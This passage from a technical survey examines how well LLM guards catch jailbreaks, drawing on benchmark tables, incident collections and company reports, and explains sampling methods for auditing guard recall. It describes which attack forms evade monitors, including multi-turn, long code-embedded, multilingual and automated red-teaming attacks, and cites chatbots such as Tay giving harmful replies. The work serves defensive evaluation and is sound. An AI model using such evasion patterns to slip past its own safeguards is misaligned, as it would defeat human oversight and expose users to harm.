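| AutoDAN | 48% | 2% | 42% | 1% |
| TAP, repeated rewriting by a language model | 46% | 6% | 94% | 7% |
| DrAttack, which splits up the request | 84% | 50% | 94% | 36% |
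| Harmful requests in Bengali | 95.2% | 79.7% | 100% | 34.9% |
| ActorAttack, several messages | 96.7% | 75.7% | 99.5% | 74.0% |
| X-Teaming, several messages | 100% | 98% | 100% | 96% |

WildGuard missed about one in thirty forum jailbreaks but at least three-quarters of the attacks spread over several messages. PromptGuard caught every forum jailbreak but almost none of the attacks in the last five rows. High recall on jailbreaks that real people shared is therefore poor evidence of high recall on other attacks, which attackers can also use.

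The three guards that did well on the forum prompts probably did so partly because those prompts were public by the end of 2023, and developers released the guards in 2024 or later. Automated attacks weren't always harder to detect, though, since WildGuard and GuardReasoner caught nearly all the GCG and AutoDAN prompts.

These forum jailbreaks also contained questions, which makes them a fairer test for content guards than empty templates. This may partly explain why WildGuard and GuardReasoner did so much better than the average guard in Young's test, which missed 45.9% of forum jailbreaks. Llama Guard's high miss rate is harder to interpret, because some of the questions are requests for legal or financial advice that its policy may allow.

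Attacks spread over several messages are a particular problem for prompt screening. ActorAttack and X-Teaming approach a harmful goal gradually, so each message may look acceptable by itself. A guard that also reads the chatbot's replies has more evidence to judge. When WildGuard screened both prompts and replies, 14.8% of ActorAttack attempts succeeded, compared with 22.7% without a guard, but 95% of X-Teaming attempts still succeeded. In the published results for reply screening, the share of attacks let through always equals the attack success rate, so those figures don't provide a separate miss rate.

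TAP and X-Teaming also adapted their prompts to the system under attack. Their results apply to persistent attackers with automated tools, and nobody knows what share of real attacks come from such attackers. WildGuard's average miss rate of 35.2% weights all nine attacks in the study equally, so it depends on which attacks Wang and colleagues chose.

PromptGuard's perfect result on forum jailbreaks seems to conflict with the 13.1% it missed in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Different thresholds are a likely reason. Piet and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless WildChat prompts, while Wang and colleagues compared guards without a common false-positive rate.

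The source of the harmless prompts also affects such a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At those thresholds, MTK, a detector that reads a chat model's activations, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chat model. Restoring the 5% rate on ToxicChat would lower recall, so recall measured at a threshold set on curated harmless prompts can be too high, even if the attacks are real.

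### Documented failures of deployed chatbots

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected conversations from incidents that had damaged a company or could have done so. They reviewed more than 700 reports from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept 68 conversations for which all or much of the text was public. For each, they wrote a corrected version in which the chatbot behaved properly.

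They tested ten moderation systems on both sets, along with three general chat models instructed to act as moderators. The published false-positive column gives the share of flagged conversations that were harmless, so the last column below instead divides the number of false alarms by the 68 corrected conversations.

| System | Incidents detected | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
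| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 | 76% | 51% |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 | 69% | 12% |
| Lakera | 38 | 56% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 50% | 25% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 | 49% | 1% |
| Llama Guard with PromptGuard | 29 | 43% | 18% |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 | 43% | 28% |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 35% | 18% |
| OpenAI moderation | 8 | 12% | 0% |
| Perspective API | 7 | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 61 | 90% | 7% |
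| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 88% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 | 75% | 3% |

Eight of the ten moderation systems detected 56% of the incidents or fewer. LLM Guard detected the most, but it also flagged half of the corrected conversations, so its detection rate overstates how well it tells the two apart. With only 68 incidents, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

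A prompt guard isn't built to catch most of these incidents. More than a third of the incidents in the review involve false or invented information, and about 10% involve replies that don't fit the conversation. For example, a user asked Microsoft's chatbot Tay whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay replied that it was made up. Someone else asked Meta's BlenderBot who is a terrorist, and it named a Dutch politician. A guard should let both questions through, because only the replies are harmful.

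Le Jeune and colleagues attribute 76% of incidents to flaws in the language model, 9% to other technical faults and 15% to intentional abuse. For systems that couldn't process a whole conversation, they counted an incident as detected if the system flagged any message from the user or the model. The detection rates therefore combine prompt screening with reply screening and can't be converted into recall on harmful prompts.

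The general chat models also had an advantage because their instructions listed the study's own ten hazard categories, including misinformation and damage to a company's brand, whereas many of the moderation systems had narrower policies. That advantage largely disappears when the requests are clearly harmful. Waibl and colleagues found that the best specialised guards matched the best general models at 93% to 96% detection, but general models still had higher median detection on three of the four jailbreak datasets in that study.

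Public incidents are also a biased sample of attacks. Attacks that a company's safeguards stopped are unlikely to make the news, so the collection leaves out many of the cases where a guard worked. Le Jeune and colleagues advise against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark. If 15% of the 68 incidents involve intentional abuse, only about ten are relevant to jailbreak detection. If a guard caught five of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would be roughly 19% to 81%.

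## Measurements reported by companies running guards

Companies that run guards have a record of everything their users type, which outside researchers lack. They can count how often a guard interrupts ordinary conversations, and Anthropic and Google have published such figures. Counting missed attacks is much harder, because someone has to find them among millions of harmless prompts. The companies mostly measure misses on attacks written by their own experts, outside testers or language models.

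### OpenAI's early work with production data

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built the classifier behind its moderation tool in 2022. Classifiers trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's own traffic. Production prompts were usually much longer and contained worked examples for the model to imitate, while public datasets were mostly short texts from sources such as Wikipedia and Twitter. The public labels also followed different definitions of harm.

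The team trained the classifier on three successively larger datasets and tested each version on production data. The first dataset had about 90,000 public examples, the next added 69,000 synthetic ones, and the last added 60,000 labelled production samples. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

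| Category | Public data | Synthetic data added | Production data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

In seven of the eight categories tested, the production samples, though fewer, raised the score more than the synthetic examples had. These scores depend on prevalence and don't give recall at any threshold, so they don't show how many more harmful prompts the final version would catch.

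Synthetic data was most useful at the start. Markov and colleagues could find almost no public examples of self-harm or extremely graphic violence, so they had GPT-3 write some from templates. This gave them enough material to train a first classifier and the human annotators. Once they had a large labelled dataset, they found that adding a lot of unchecked synthetic text made the classifier worse.

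The team looked for rare kinds of harm in real traffic using active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production samples and the team labelled about 2,000 of them. Some were random, some had high scores, and some had scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Self-harm appeared in 0.09% of randomly chosen samples and 1.85% of those chosen by active learning, or about two and 37 examples in a batch of 2,000. For hateful threats, the shares were 0.03% and 0.67%. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random sampling had in every category.

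A batch chosen this way is good for training but gives a misleading recall, because the harmful prompts the guard misses have low scores and enter the batch only through its random part. But a purely random sample contains very few harmful prompts. If 0.09% of prompts involve self-harm, a random sample of 5,500 would include about five of them, far too few to measure recall in that category.

A classifier trained on production data from one service also may not work well on another. The moderation tool was trained on OpenAI's traffic but missed most of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat, partly because of its threshold.

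### Refusals and misses in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's classifiers check prompts and replies for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. They learn mainly from examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a version for chemical weapons on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from the company's chatbot, Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Given sampling error alone, the true increase could be roughly 0.24 to 0.59 points.

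To measure misses, the team created 5,681 jailbreak attempts using techniques it had left out of the classifiers' training. The chatbot blocked more than 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. Both figures include refusals by the chat model itself. If the classifiers didn't undo any of those refusals, they stopped about 94% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

That is a strong result on a narrow test, since all the attempts were aimed at the same ten questions about chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, within set limits on false alarms. The 5,681 attempts appear to be part of that dataset, so the 95% may be slightly too high even though the techniques were new to the classifiers.

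The outside testers hired to break the classifiers worked on an earlier prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. On a sample of their prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against the chat model alone and 0.5% with the classifiers in place. The 0.5% success rate and the 0.38-point rise in refusals come from different systems, so together they don't describe the robustness and convenience of either one.

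A refusal rate also reveals almost nothing about recall. With prevalence p, recall r and false-positive rate f, the share of traffic that a guard flags is

q = pr + (1 − p)f.

Suppose that ten conversations in a million seek help with a weapon, and the guard flags 500. The flag rate is 0.05% whether the guard caught all ten and wrongly flagged 490 others, or caught none and wrongly flagged 500. The flag rate would limit recall only if harmful conversations were more common than flags, because recall can't exceed the flag rate divided by the share of conversations that are harmful. A low refusal rate isn't evidence of good detection either, since a guard that never flagged anything would have the lowest rate.

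*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports refusal rates for four later systems and the results of testers' attacks. The last column counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|
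| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage version, with a cheaper first check | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Production version, with an activation probe | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The appendix describes the refusal rates as those of the first week after deployment, but the main text attributes the 0.050% to a shadow deployment on production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. In a shadow deployment, a classifier normally scores live traffic without blocking any of it.

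Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.050% refusal rate with 0.38% for the 2025 system, which probably overstates the improvement because that system had a different constitution and looser limits on false alarms. The first row of the table is a better baseline. It shows the same team's rebuild of the older design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%.

The first two rows also offer a rare check of how well public chat logs substitute for a company's own traffic. The team set the thresholds of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%, so WildChat overstated refusals by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6. An error of that size may be acceptable for an operator without its own traffic. The comparison does not measure how well public jailbreaks substitute for real attacks.

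The vulnerability rates divide a few successful strategies by all the queries that active testers sent, including early drafts and failed variations, so they are not miss rates. The production version's rate comes from a single vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. That range includes the older design's rate, so chance could explain the difference between the two rates.

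One test came closer to measuring a miss rate. It used about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was never used as training data. With a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best activation probe alone. These testers were trying to break the system for money, and other attackers may use cruder methods or spend far longer on a single attack.

A company's overall recall also depends on whether its guard is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological-weapon classifiers didn't run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. Any harmful requests in those exchanges went undetected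 by the classifiers, but tests of the classifiers wouldn't count them as misses.

### Google's tests on different kinds of prompt

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) measures how misses vary with the form of an attack. The Google DeepMind study covers requests for help with cyber-attacks and compares activation probes with Gemini models that were simply instructed to classify each prompt. Its findings informed the probes that Google now uses with Gemini.

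The team used nine kinds of prompt but trained and tuned the probes on only some of them. No individual prompt appears in more than one column.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless long coding prompts | no | no | yes |
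| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Attacks over several messages | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Existing jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks from automated red teaming | no | no | yes |

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on validation data that contains only ordinary short prompts and short attacks. None of the ordinary prompts in that data involve coding, while all of those in the test do. The researchers deliberately kept the two sets different so that they wouldn't tune the threshold to the distribution they tested on. An operator faces the same difficulty because it has to set a threshold before the next month's prompts arrive. Fomin's tests on withheld datasets had already shown how much the best threshold can vary from one source to another.

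The choice of threshold also reflects how rare attacks are. The team minimised an error measure in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks.

One experimental probe flagged only 1.1% of the ordinary short test prompts but 82% of the harmless long ones. Short and long prompts need separate testing because a test restricted to short prompts would have made this probe look usable.

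The next table gives miss rates for seven of the 16 detectors. AlphaEvolve, named in one row, is a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score.

| Detector | Short attacks | Long attacks | Several messages | Existing jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 20.9% | 10.6% |
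| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% | 10.6% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% |
| Standard attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% |
| Early AlphaEvolve probe | 9.3% | 7.8% | 33.2% | 42.3% |
| Simple linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The selected probe and the standard attention probe differ by less than two points on short attacks and by 85 points on long ones. The long attacks hide a harmful request before, after or among entire code repositories. A standard attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so the harmless code can outweigh the request. The selected probe scores every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest score.

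Across all 16 detectors, miss rates range from 8% to 16% on short attacks and from zero to 99% on long ones. The Spearman correlation between miss rates on short attacks and those on other attacks is 0.47 for long attacks, 0.39 for attacks over several messages, and 0.44 for existing jailbreaks. None reaches the value of about 0.50 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level with 16 detectors. The exact values deserve little weight because many of the detectors are variants of one another and their false-positive rates differ. An operator could still use a test on short attacks to weed out the weakest detectors, but not to predict miss rates on the other kinds of attack.

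It is hard to predict even whether jailbreak tricks will raise or lower a probe's miss rate. Google made the jailbreak set by applying known tricks to the same requests it tested as short attacks. The tricks cut the selected probe's miss rate from 8.6% to 2.4%, perhaps because unusual wording makes a prompt look more suspicious, but raised the early AlphaEvolve probe's from 9.3% to 42.3%.

Training on a kind of prompt didn't guarantee good results on it either. In the test, the selected probe missed 26.3% of attacks spread over several messages, though it had trained on such attacks, and 3.0% of long attacks, which it had never trained on. It missed 42.5% of attacks from automated red teaming, which recast the short requests as stories, compared with 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

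The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain. This combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide. Weighted error is the study's main measure, and it can fall because there are fewer false alarms, even if the detectors miss just as many attacks.

Only the harmless prompts in this study come from real traffic. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of the short coding prompts and 1.2% of the long ones, which the team built by attaching code repositories to users' coding requests. Security experts curated the short attacks, and the team built the other attack sets with automated methods. The table therefore shows how sensitive each detector is to the form of a request. To estimate a single miss rate for Gemini's users from the table, Google would need to know how common each form is among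 real attacks.

### Recall figures in OpenAI's 2026 system cards

Some system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, include guard recall. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the system monitoring conversations about biology and cybersecurity caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. For prompts alone, recall was 87.7% in biology and 74.9% in cybersecurity.

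These figures are closer to real use than most because some test cases come from production traffic. But OpenAI built the set to be difficult. It includes borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from traffic, conversations supplied by OpenAI's investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour the company hadn't seen in production.

The resulting recall could underestimate or overestimate recall on real traffic. Borderline cases are presumably harder to detect than the average harmful prompt, which lowers the measured recall. The investigators' cases raise it because they include only misuse that someone noticed, so the set leaves out any attack that both the monitor and the investigators missed.

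The card also states that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. An increase in blocks could come from better recall, more false alarms or more attacks. The increase can't be converted into a recall figure without the number of attacks that got through.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test that used prompts designed to produce forbidden images. A grader decided which of the images broke OpenAI's rules. The prompt and image checks together caught 658 of 685 such images, or 96.1%. In the model's thinking mode, where it reasons before drawing, they caught 406 of 464, or 87.5%. OpenAI warns that the test doesn't represent what users normally request.

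The prompt check's own recall was 77.2% in the standard mode and 47.8% in thinking mode, even though the prompts were the same. The thinking model turned many of the forbidden requests into acceptable images, so those requests dropped out of the calculation. The remaining requests were probably harder to recognise. Karne found a similar pattern in text, where guards did worse on the requests that a chat model would answer. A guard's recall on harmful output can therefore fall when the model it protects becomes safer.

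None of the recall figures in either card, or the Anthropic and Google miss rates described above, come from a random sample of real-user traffic. OpenAI again used difficult production requests in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, but it compared the chat model's replies rather than measuring what a guard catches.

OpenAI does label random samples of conversations, but to measure how often its chat models produce harmful text before any guard acts. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data. It had the new model rewrite the last reply in each and used an automatic grader to look for violations. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. The same method could be used to test a guard by checking which violations the guard catches,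 but at that rate, finding 100 harassing replies would require grading about 1.2 million conversations.

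## How recall on live traffic can be estimated

An operator can estimate its guard's precision by checking a few hundred flagged prompts. Estimating recall also requires finding harmful prompts that the guard missed.

The direct method is to label a random sample of all traffic. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, finding 300 harmful ones takes about 300,000 labels, or 2,500 hours of work at 30 seconds per prompt. If the guard had flagged 270 of the 300, its recall would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%.

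Random sampling requires fewer labels when the policy covers many kinds of content. When Markov and colleagues labelled random samples of OpenAI's production traffic, 3.4% fell into at least one category of undesired content. At that rate, labelling about 8,800 prompts would yield 300 harmful ones. An operator concerned mainly with rare, dangerous requests would need far more labels.

### Letting another classifier choose the prompts

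One shortcut is to label only the prompts that a second classifier picks out as suspicious. When Markov and colleagues chose samples with a classifier, about 40% were labelled undesired, compared with 3.4% of random samples. But a test set built this way contains only the harmful prompts that the second classifier could recognise.

In this invented example, the second classifier selects 600 of 1,000 harmful prompts.

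| | Selected | Not selected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Flagged by the guard | 540 | 200 | 740 |
| Guard's recall | 90% | 50% | 74% |

If s is the share of harmful prompts that the classifier selects, r<sub>1</sub> the guard's recall on those and r<sub>0</sub> its recall on the rest, then

true recall = s·r<sub>1</sub> + (1 − s)·r<sub>0</sub>.

Labelling only the prompts that the classifier selects measures r<sub>1</sub>, the guard's recall on the attacks among them. This overestimates recall on all attacks if the guard does worse on those the classifier misses, which is likely when the guard and the classifier rely on the same explicit words. Selection causes no bias if the guard does equally well on both groups.

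ToxicChat can slightly overstate a guard's recall. Lin and colleagues treated prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless and scored guards only on the hand-labelled prompts, so toxic prompts lost to this filter never count as misses. In their trial, the filter lost one of 48 toxic prompts (2.1%, 95% confidence interval 0.05% to 11%).

Suppose a guard has 90% recall on the hand-labelled part and misses every toxic prompt that Perspective removed. Its true recall would be 88% if Perspective removed 2.1% of the toxic prompts, and 80% if it removed 11%. The filter therefore probably inflates recall on ToxicChat by two points at most. The differences between guards on that set are much larger.

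OpenAI's moderation tool has a larger influence on other datasets. Rao and colleagues used it to label the 1,888 real-user prompts in WildGuard's training data, half as harmful and half as harmless. This doesn't inflate WildGuard's score on WildGuardTest, which has synthetic prompts and human labels. But if someone used those real-user prompts as a test set, OpenAI's tool would have 100% recall because it supplied the labels, although it caught only 12% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat. *BingoGuard* (2025), which presents another guard, draws 10,000 prompts from WildChat that the same tool had flagged.

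Selection is most misleading when the test under study also decides which cases to check. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 patients have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in five.

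Among the patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But the 40 biopsies after a normal scan represent 400 patients, so the five cases the scan missed represent about 50. Scaling up both groups gives 67 detected cases out of 117, or 57%.

### Estimating recall from two detectors

If an operator has two detectors, their overlap gives a rough estimate of recall without human labels. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. *On the estimation of population size* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2017) calls the result the Lincoln-Petersen estimate and warns that its main assumption, independence between the two catches, often fails.

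Suppose detector A flags a share *a* of all prompts, detector B flags a share *b*, and both flag a share *m*. If their misses are independent and neither flags any harmless prompts, then A's recall is *m/b*, B's recall is *m/a*, and the share of harmful prompts is *ab/m*.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, ran two tools on users' messages in that collection. Detoxify, an open-source classifier for abusive text, flagged 8.12% of them, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. These percentages give the following estimates:

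- Detoxify's recall is 3.73/6.05, or 62%.
- OpenAI's recall is 3.73/8.12, or 46%.
- The share of toxic messages is 8.12% × 6.05%/3.73%, or 13.2%.

At least one of the two tools flagged 10.46% of messages, so about 2.7% of all messages would be toxic but missed by both. The estimates provide little evidence about dangerous requests, because 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged were sexual.

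The 46% is the share of Detoxify's flagged messages that OpenAI's tool also flags, so it equals the recall that OpenAI's tool would have on a test set selected by Detoxify and has the same bias. If both tools tend to miss the same messages, their overlap is too large and both recall estimates are too high. For example, with the same flag rates and overlap, 20% of WildChat messages might be toxic instead of 13.2%. Recall would then be 41% for Detoxify and 30% for OpenAI's tool.

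Karne found correlated misses in 15 of 21 pairs of monitors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two language models often give the same wrong answer, especially when both are accurate. Replacing a weak detector with a stronger one may therefore not make the misses independent.

Even mild dependence between samples can make the estimate of missed cases too low. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) gives an example with three samples, where the estimate assumes that the first two are independent, but the second includes 60% of the cases in the first and 50% of the others. The three samples together miss 12.5% of all cases, while the estimate is only 4.6%.

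Recall estimates can be too low if one tool flags harmless messages that the other doesn't. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, but they don't give an exact share. If only half of those flags were correct, and all the shared flags were correct, estimated recall would rise to 76% for Detoxify and 63% for OpenAI's tool. If both tools wrongly flagged the same harmless messages, the original estimates would be too high.

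False flags can greatly inflate the standard estimate. In a simulation in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022), which used an error-prone test and 500 true cases, that estimate averaged about 697. An operator who overestimated the number of harmful prompts by that much would underestimate a guard's recall.

More data doesn't solve either problem. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) applies the method to two ways of searching 2,000 market descriptions, which found 49 and 56 relevant markets, 30 of them in common. The estimated total is 91, with a 95% confidence interval of 78 to 104. The interval accounts only for sampling error, and according to the paper, positive dependence between the searches makes the estimate too low. WildChat has over 2.6 million turns, so an interval calculated the same way would be extremely narrow but just as unreliable.

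An operator can correct for false flags by having people label a sample of the flagged prompts. Correcting for correlated misses requires labels for prompts that neither detector flagged.

### Auditing flagged and unflagged prompts

An audit that samples flagged and unflagged prompts separately needs no assumption about a second detector. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) analyses this design for document searches. Here is an invented audit of a guard that screened a million prompts:

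1. The guard flagged 10,000 prompts. Reviewers label all of them and find that 6,000 are harmful.
2. Reviewers label a random 3,000 of the other 990,000 prompts and find three harmful ones.
3. Three in 3,000 is 0.1%, so the guard missed an estimated 990 harmful prompts.
4. Estimated recall is 6,000/(6,000 + 990), or 86%.

Three harmful prompts in 3,000 are consistent with a true rate between about 0.02% and 0.29%. The guard could therefore have missed between about 200 and 2,900 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 67% to 97%. One more miss in the sample would lower the estimate to 82%, and one fewer would raise it to 90%. If the reviewers found none, the estimate would be 100%, but the interval would still extend down to 83%.

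Cronin and Vickers point out the same weakness in medical studies. In their scan example, the corrected recall rises from 77% to 87% if one diseased patient is found after a normal scan instead of two. The estimate in the guard audit is also biased upward by about half a point on average.

Labelling all 10,000 flagged prompts would make the recall estimate only slightly more precise than labelling a random sample. If reviewers labelled a random 1,000 and found 600 harmful ones, the estimated number of harmful prompts among all those flagged would be 6,000, give or take about 300. An error of that size would change recall by less than one percentage point.

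Sampling flagged and unflagged prompts separately also saves few labels compared with a simple random sample. The smaller audit uses 4,000 labels, 1,000 for flagged prompts and 3,000 for the rest. A random sample of 4,000 prompts from all traffic would contain about 28 harmful ones. If the guard had flagged 24 of them, the interval for recall would be 67% to 96%, almost the same as the smaller audit's. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of misses, since both designs find only three or four.

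### Sampling more where misses are likely

Auditors can find more misses with the same number of labels by using a classifier's scores to guide the sampling. In stratified sampling, they divide the unflagged prompts into groups by score and draw a random sample from each. If group h has N<sub>h</sub> prompts, and reviewers find k<sub>h</sub> harmful ones among the n<sub>h</sub> they label, the estimated number of misses is

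M = Σ N<sub>h</sub> · k<sub>h</sub>/n<sub>h</sub>.

Every prompt still has a chance of entering the sample, and people decide whether each sampled prompt is harmful. A poor classifier therefore makes the audit less efficient but doesn't bias the estimated number of misses.

Suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged prompts scored just below the threshold and include 800 of the 990 misses. The other 950,000 scored low and include the remaining 190. The most efficient allocation gives each group labels in proportion to N<sub>h</sub>√(p<sub>h</sub>(1 − p<sub>h</sub>)), where N<sub>h</sub> is the number of prompts in the group and p<sub>h</sub> is the share that are harmful. With 3,000 labels, the first group gets about 900 and the second about 2,100. The standard error of the estimated number of misses is then about 350, compared with about 570 if the 3,000 prompts were sampled at random. Random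 sampling would need about 8,100 labels to reach the same standard error.

However, jailbreaks that the classifier scores as completely harmless remain very hard to count. Reviewers would have about a 65% chance of finding none of the 190 low-scoring misses, and finding one would add about 450 to the estimate.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, measured the savings on Reddit. The Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation, and Wei et al. argue that this should mean precision and recall. In one of their tests, a simple keyword filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of toxic comments.

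For the Reddit test, Wei and colleagues used a classifier to divide visible comments into eight equal groups and labelled 50 from each for personal attacks. They then calculated how many labels they would need to estimate the share of attacks to within 20% of its value. The last column gives the share of attacks that moderators removed. This is an upper limit because they assumed that every removed comment was an attack.

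| Community | Attacks among visible comments | Labels, random | Labels, stratified | Recall of moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 7.0% | 1,401 | 1,033 | 10% |
| r/AskReddit | 4.75% | 2,142 | 1,425 | 13% |
| r/wow | 4.25% | 2,455 | 2,078 | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 4.0% | 2,567 | 1,488 | 18% |
| r/sex | 3.0% | 3,556 | 2,477 | 41% |
| r/legaladvice | 1.5% | 7,591 | 5,027 | 84% |

Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 42%, and by up to half in a simulation with comments on news sites. These comments contained far more violations than most chatbot traffic is likely to. Wei and colleagues calculate that at 0.1% prevalence, random sampling would need about 96,000 labels for the same relative precision.

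The published confidence intervals for recall look too narrow. The interval for r/legaladvice is 81% to 86%, but 1.5% of 400 labels is only six comments. If those 400 were a simple random sample, the interval would be about 70% to 93%, and stratification would narrow it only modestly.

The precision of the estimate also depends on how labels are allocated among groups of examples. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, reduced the number of labels needed to estimate a text classifier's accuracy by up to about 60%. On another dataset, giving every group the same number of labels made the estimate less precise than random sampling for most of the grouping methods they tried.

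Importance sampling gives each prompt its own probability of selection instead of dividing prompts into groups. If each draw selects prompt i with probability q<sub>i</sub>, and z<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a missed harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, the estimate after n draws is

M = (1/n) Σ z<sub>i</sub>/q<sub>i</sub>.

Suspicious prompts are sampled more often, and each one is given less weight in the estimate to compensate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested this approach on 342,035 cases from a company's classifier, which was wrong on 0.44% of them. The table shows how many times more labels random sampling would need to reach the same average squared error.

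| Method | With 500 labels | With 2,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Importance sampling | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Both combined | 6.3 | 4.5 |

These figures are for the overall error rate, which includes false alarms, so the savings could be quite different for a guard's recall. Poorly chosen probabilities can also make importance sampling less efficient than random sampling. On a small breast cancer dataset, importance sampling alone was slightly less efficient, though the combined method still helped.

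Adaptive methods update the sampling probabilities as labels come in. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) presents one designed for data in which as few as one case in a million is positive. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested an adaptive method and their own combined method on handwritten digits. With 1,400 labels, the adaptive method was 12.8 times as efficient as random sampling, and the combined method was 9.3 times as efficient.

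*Low-Shot Validation* (Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues, 2021) estimated F1 for rare kinds of image with up to ten times fewer labels than competing methods. It did this by sampling only from the highest-scoring images, but the paper acknowledges that this can miss false negatives. This is riskier for a guard, because an attacker may have worded a jailbreak specifically to get a low score. An audit of recall should therefore give even the lowest-scoring prompts some chance of being selected.

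### When annotators disagree

All these estimates treat the human labels as correct, but people often disagree about which prompts are harmful. In WildGuardTest, the three annotators' judgements of prompt harm have a Fleiss' kappa of 0.55. In terms of observed and chance agreement, the formula is

κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance).

About 46% of the prompts in that set are harmful, so chance agreement is about 50%. A kappa of 0.55 therefore means two annotators agree on roughly 78% of prompts.

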